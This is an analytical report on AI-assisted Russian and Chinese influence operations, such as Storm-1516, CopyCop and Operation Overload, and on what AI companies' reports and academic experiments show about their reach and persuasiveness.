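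None of the four steps requires AI. Meta removed accounts and what it called "crude ads" for the spoofed sites in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The operators later used AI to produce more material for these sites, which still relied on the credibility of the sites they copied. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judge that some of the copies were convincing but that the operation attracted little engagement outside existing pro-Kremlin communities. Better articles would not have solved this, because readers had to click on a link from an unknown account or an advertisement before they could see them.

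### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka or Storm-1679, borrows trusted names too, but puts them in short videos. Its operators add real broadcasters' logos and AI-generated voices, so that a police chief or a politician seems to endorse a false story. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, the operation promoted *Olympics Has Fallen*, a fake film that impersonated the actor Tom Cruise and attacked the International Olympic Committee.

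The operators also send their fakes straight to journalists. *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish disinformation research company CheckFirst, recorded more than 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers and nearly 600 pieces of falsified content after September 2024. CheckFirst considers these organizations the operation's main targets. They need far longer to check a fake than the operators need to make one, and publishing a correction shows the claim to new readers.

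In September 2026, the operation turned to the US midterm elections. It used deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Other clips imitated CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times* and targeted Senate candidates in at least nine states. US officials still considered the Russian campaign less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). They and outside researchers saw even less activity linked to China.

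Meduza, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that posts from Russian bots on X gained as many as 200,000 views within an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Genuine interest fades gradually, so a view count that jumps and then freezes points to bots. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* judged that Overload and similar operations had probably not substantially shaped opinion. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* says the people who run Overload remain unidentified, although Graphika ties the operation to the Kremlin.

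### CopyCop and Storm-1516

CopyCop mass-produces fake news outlets. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, runs the network, which uses language models to rewrite and translate articles from real media for invented local newspapers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found AI prompts pasted into articles by mistake and nearly identical headlines on different sites. CopyCop created about 300 sites in 2025, 94 of them aimed at Germany, according to Recorded Future figures cited in Apostol (2025), *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025*.

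Storm-1516 invents the scandals that such sites publish. Its videos typically show a supposed whistle-blower or victim, sometimes played by an amateur actor and sometimes by an actor whose face the operators have swapped for someone else's. According to VIGINUM's analysis of 77 of its operations up to March 2025, a disposable or paid account posts the story, foreign media may repeat it, and pro-Russian accounts and other Russian networks then amplify it. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center counted more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026.

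Operators also give the fake outlets and their reporters a history. For one French fabrication, they had prepared 91 earlier articles under the supposed reporter's name, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*. In Armenia, they appear to have taken over previously used web addresses, including one that had belonged to a travel company. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) found fluent Armenian articles on three such sites containing isolated Russian words, some with correct Armenian endings. DFRLab suspects automated translation from Russian. Operators also reuse web addresses. Of at least 72 sites that CheckFirst (2026) linked to Storm-1516 in late 2025, 17 used addresses that had also hosted fake news sites aimed at French municipal elections.

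The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization, for directing and subsidizing deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 US election. VIGINUM thinks the center may make and distribute Storm-1516's content. Press reports had accused a suspected officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, of financing the operation. VIGINUM found further links to him but could not confirm that he was directly involved.

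### High visibility or minimal engagement?

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, which seems to conflict with the VIGINUM finding they cite, that the operation had achieved very high visibility. But the VIGINUM report they link to is about Storm-1516. Some analysts, including Recorded Future, use both names for one network, while VIGINUM treats CopyCop as a separate operation that publishes and launders material for several Russian campaigns, with Storm-1516 among the main beneficiaries.

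One finding concerns reactions to posts from a network of fake newspapers, while the other concerns how widely Storm-1516's stories circulated, including through influencers and politicians. Both can be right, because a story can spread widely even if few people react to the site that hosts it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the fabrications, which is enough for Category Five on the Breakout Scale.

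Posts can draw many views but few interactions, as they did in the Armenian campaigns. Before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, Storm-1516 spread stories about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, including false claims that he would hand over territory and admit 250,000 refugees. DFRLab examined 475 X posts from 15 of these campaigns and found that they had 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, about one for every 850 views. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and bots can add views.

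Most of the viewers were probably not Armenian voters. English accounted for 91% of the posts, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns, so DFRLab concluded that the operators mainly wanted to shape foreign views of Armenia. DFRLab also has moderate confidence that some accounts were paid to spread the material. One pro-Trump X user had said that a pro-Kremlin figure paid him $100 a post, and at least seven accounts in the Armenian data belonged to a network of commercial marketing accounts that had promoted Storm-1516 stories before Hungary's election.

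### The US midterms of 2026

A fake story about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, shows how the distribution chain works. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the vote, an X account created the previous month posted two videos that baselessly accused him of sexual assault. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that 15 accounts immediately shared the post. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign propaganda at Clemson University, identified them as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. Researchers already knew all three from earlier Storm-1516 stories, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other users then pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists.

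The threat intelligence company Alethea counted about 857,000 views for one video within 24 hours, and NBC News later found more than 1.3 million for a single post. By the evening of 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had deleted their posts. The bots spread the video first, but it needed the large accounts to reach an existing audience.

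The quality of the fakes varied. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth College, considered the Talarico material likely AI-generated but called a video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, a "fairly low-tech fake". The activist outlet YAC News reports in *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) that the operators had dubbed a real local newscast with synthetic voices. A former Brown intern whose photograph appeared in the video said the claims attributed to her were completely made up. MPR News reports in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) that X removed the original posts about both candidates, but copies with hundreds of shares were still online on 27 October.

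Linvill doubts that such videos change many minds and thinks the operators try to reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, suspects that in the last days of a campaign the operators care less about opinions than about provoking enough anger or fear to affect who votes.

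## What do Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and independent researchers report about the effect?

Microsoft collects samples of the content used in influence operations, Meta can examine the accounts that spread it on Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI can read what operators type into ChatGPT. The companies report far more about what operators made and where it spread than about whether anyone believed it. Most of the evidence on belief comes from academic experiments, in which researchers show people material to read or watch.

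### Microsoft's monthly counts

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center tracks state influence campaigns. Microsoft says the center's work builds on technical signals that its threat intelligence staff collect. The *Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025) charts the number of "assessed AI content samples" from adversary states by the date they appeared online. These are items that analysts found, judged to be AI content and attributed to a state adversary group.

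The text of the report gives no monthly figures, and press accounts of the chart differ. AP (2025) reported more than 200 samples in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), writing in California Insider, put the increase since July 2024 at more than fourfold. Both can be right. Because the chart's scale ends at 250, AP's wording allows for as many as 125 samples in July 2024, and Zhou's for only about 60. On either account, there were fewer than 25 in July 2023.

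The rise is steep, but the numbers are small compared with the output of a single network such as CopyCop. Part of the increase may also come from analysts looking harder for AI content and getting better at recognising it.

Microsoft also scores each sample's impact by what is at stake, how far the content reaches and how long it persists. It writes that AI has made influence operations "more effective", but neither the counts nor the impact scores measure whether audiences changed their minds. Microsoft also describes a new "AI-first" operator that floods the information space to numb audiences and exhaust detection systems.

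Microsoft was more cautious in April 2024, when it reported that China was experimenting more with AI-generated memes, video and audio but had little success in swaying audiences with them. In a second report, on Russian interference in the US election, it judged that AI-altered material worked better than wholly synthetic material, and audio better than video. It also thought that impersonations of lesser-known people were more convincing than fakes of world leaders, which fits the later Ukrainian deepfakes of lawmakers and officials.

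The 2026 edition came out on 1 October, the same day as Cox (2026), *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. In the introduction, Microsoft (2026) discusses AI mainly in terms of cyberattack and defence and gives no newer monthly count of synthetic content.

### Meta's verdict on the 2024 elections

Meta sees more of how content spreads than Microsoft and OpenAI do because it runs the platforms. It can check where an account logs in and who pays for its advertisements, and it counts the networks and accounts it removes.

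In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, published in December 2024, Meta concluded that deepfakes had not caused the disruption on its services that many people had feared. During the year's major elections, AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checking partners rated. Meta removed about 20 new covert operations that year and judged that AI had given the operators only incremental gains in productivity and content generation.

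The 1% figure is a share of the items that fact-checkers examined, and it leaves out any AI content they did not recognise. It also does not measure how many people saw each item. Meta has since ended its US fact-checking programme, so it has no directly comparable figure for the 2026 midterms.

Meta's threat report for the first quarter of 2025 described networks from China, Iran and Romania, which the company said it had removed before they built authentic audiences. Meta also supplied the lead for one of OpenAI's 2026 investigations, "No Bell", and banned the Facebook pages involved. The largest page OpenAI mentions had about 3,000 followers.

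### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI can see an operation's prompts and drafts, and sometimes the operators' reports to their superiors. Its investigators search the internet for matching text to find out what happened to the content, then grade the operation on the six-category Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Reported in 2026 | Likely origin | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | February | Russia | Top of Category Three | Wide spread on X and Telegram |
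| No Bell | February | Russia | Low end of Category Four | Articles on African news sites |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June | China | No separate rating | No evidence of meaningful breakout |
| Tech and Tariffs | June | China | Category One | One platform, little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute | August | Russia | Lower end of Category Three | Several platforms, some sign of real audiences |

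OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers both Chinese clusters, Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs. The operators of Data Center Bandwagon posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. The Tech and Tariffs operators produced comments and cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. OpenAI gives the Category One rating in its discussion of Tech and Tariffs. The rating would not fit Data Center Bandwagon well, because that cluster's content appeared on several platforms.

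A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. Fish Food supplied content to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat it and kept the rating at Three. No Bell had almost no following on social media but reached Four because African news websites published its articles. Many appeared under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

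An influence operation may depend very little on AI. The operators behind the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel, used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The posts drew few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

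A Russian operation called "Dark Clark" received a higher rating than any in the table. OpenAI placed it in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators ran the Social Research Center, a front organisation in Latin America, and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But the operation relied heavily on real people and a plausible institution, as much of what the center published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

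### One prompt, six accounts

Fish Food also allows an unusually direct comparison of similar texts posted by different accounts. An operator used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

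The first tweet drew about 2,600 times as many views as the second, but its account also had about 725 times as many followers. The large account got roughly 0.25 views per follower and the small one 0.07, a gap of less than fourfold. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

That is plausible, but one batch is not enough to prove it. The six tweets had different wording, and the accounts may have differed in when they posted, how X's recommendation system ranked them or what share of their followers were fake. OpenAI reports exact figures only for the two extremes. Above all, the batch contained no human-written tweets. A proper test would randomly assign AI-written and human-written messages to many accounts and compare the results.

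Another case shows that views depend on more than follower numbers. OpenAI examined a TikTok channel with an AI newsreader, run by the Russian operation "Stop News". The channel had about 1,900 followers and posted 56 videos, one of which drew 63,300 views and another only 87. TikTok also recommends videos to people who do not follow the channel, which may explain the difference. OpenAI saw no sign that other users re-shared the videos or that news media cited them.

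### Is the material getting better?

In *Cheap Tricks*, a November 2025 study for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that AI had made influence operations faster and larger, but that the output was mostly low quality and reached few real users. More worryingly, Two Six Technologies, a US national security contractor, found in 2026 that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X increasingly behaved like humans and used AI to add pictures and translate posts for new audiences. It had trained machine-learning models to identify inauthentic accounts and used them to study accounts from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

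Graphika's and Two Six's findings are compatible because Graphika's analysts judged the content and its reach, whereas Two Six studied how accounts behave. A convincing account can still post crude content that nobody shares. Two Six's findings are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's. Microsoft describes operators who flood the internet with synthetic material, while Two Six reports that Russia and China are adapting their accounts instead. They may be describing different operators, since Microsoft says some AI-first groups appear to work semi-independently of any state.

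Two Six's result also depends on its software. Nobody has confirmed who runs the accounts it studied, so any errors in classifying accounts as inauthentic carry over into the trend. The company sells governments help in countering foreign influence, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is becoming more sophisticated. This interest does not invalidate the finding, but it is a reason to seek replication.

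### What happens when people read or watch it

The best field evidence on production comes from a single website, DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*, studied the site before and after it began using an OpenAI language model in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults and found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

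The operators benefited because they got more material without losing persuasiveness. But DC Weekly may have changed in other ways at the same time, and there was no similar site without AI for comparison. The survey also could not show how many people would have found the site on their own.

In an earlier experiment, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested more than 8,000 Americans on claims taken from real foreign propaganda (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with about 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read articles by GPT-3, which was already an old model. Written propaganda can therefore shift stated opinions, at least just after someone reads it, and AI-generated propaganda can be nearly as persuasive as the original. The experiment did not test whether the shift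 lasts or survives opposing arguments.

Video does not seem to deceive people more than audio or text does. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger presented invented political scandals to more than 5,700 Americans as video, audio or text. The deepfake videos convinced nearly half of their viewers, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing. The researchers made their videos before the current generators existed, so video might deceive more people than the other formats today.

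Labeling a video as fake may not stop it from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky told participants that a video of someone confessing to wrongdoing was fake. Many who believed the warning still let the video influence their judgment of the person's guilt. The videos did not show politicians, about whom viewers often already have firm opinions.

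### Doubt about real footage

Deepfakes may also do harm by giving people a reason to reject genuine recordings. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022, a period that included the Zelensky surrender video. They sorted the tweets by theme and found that much of the misinformation consisted of users calling real footage fake. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes.

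The study, published in *PLOS ONE*, shows that such doubt existed, but not that deepfakes caused it. People who tweet about deepfakes are not typical of the public, and some may have used the word "deepfake" just to dismiss footage they disliked.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by falsely dismissing real reports of their scandals as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but largely failed when it was a video. If viewers have since become more suspicious of video, the tactic may now work better.

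### What the counts leave out

The companies' figures cover only operations that somebody detected, so they probably overrepresent careless operators. The companies also select which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, not as typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common an activity is.

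No company sees everything that an operator does with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one actor whose work appeared in separate investigations by OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could compare findings in that case, but this is impossible when operators use open-weight models, as the Chinese "cyber special operations" teams claimed to do. If company safeguards improve, some operators will probably move to such models, and the number of detected cases could fall while the activity continues.

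Some parts of a detected operation may be impossible to assess. OpenAI rated the public side of one operation, "Vague Focus", at the low end of Category Two, but had too little evidence to assess its social engineering (tricking selected people into giving up information or access).

Even complete counts of views and engagement would not show whether people believed what they saw. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question. She co-wrote the January 2023 forecast of more persuasive messages.

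The companies also have a stake in the answer. Microsoft sells security products and may benefit from alarm. OpenAI sells the models that operators misuse, so its finding that AI content was not the decisive factor serves its interests. OpenAI has a further conflict of interest in its June report, because both Chinese campaigns attacked things that matter to its business: the expansion of data centres and the security of ChatGPT users' data. However, it acknowledged that public concern about energy prices was real and rated the campaign against itself at the bottom of the scale. It also published the Category Five rating for Dark Clark, which it would have had good reason to omit if it were concerned only with its image.
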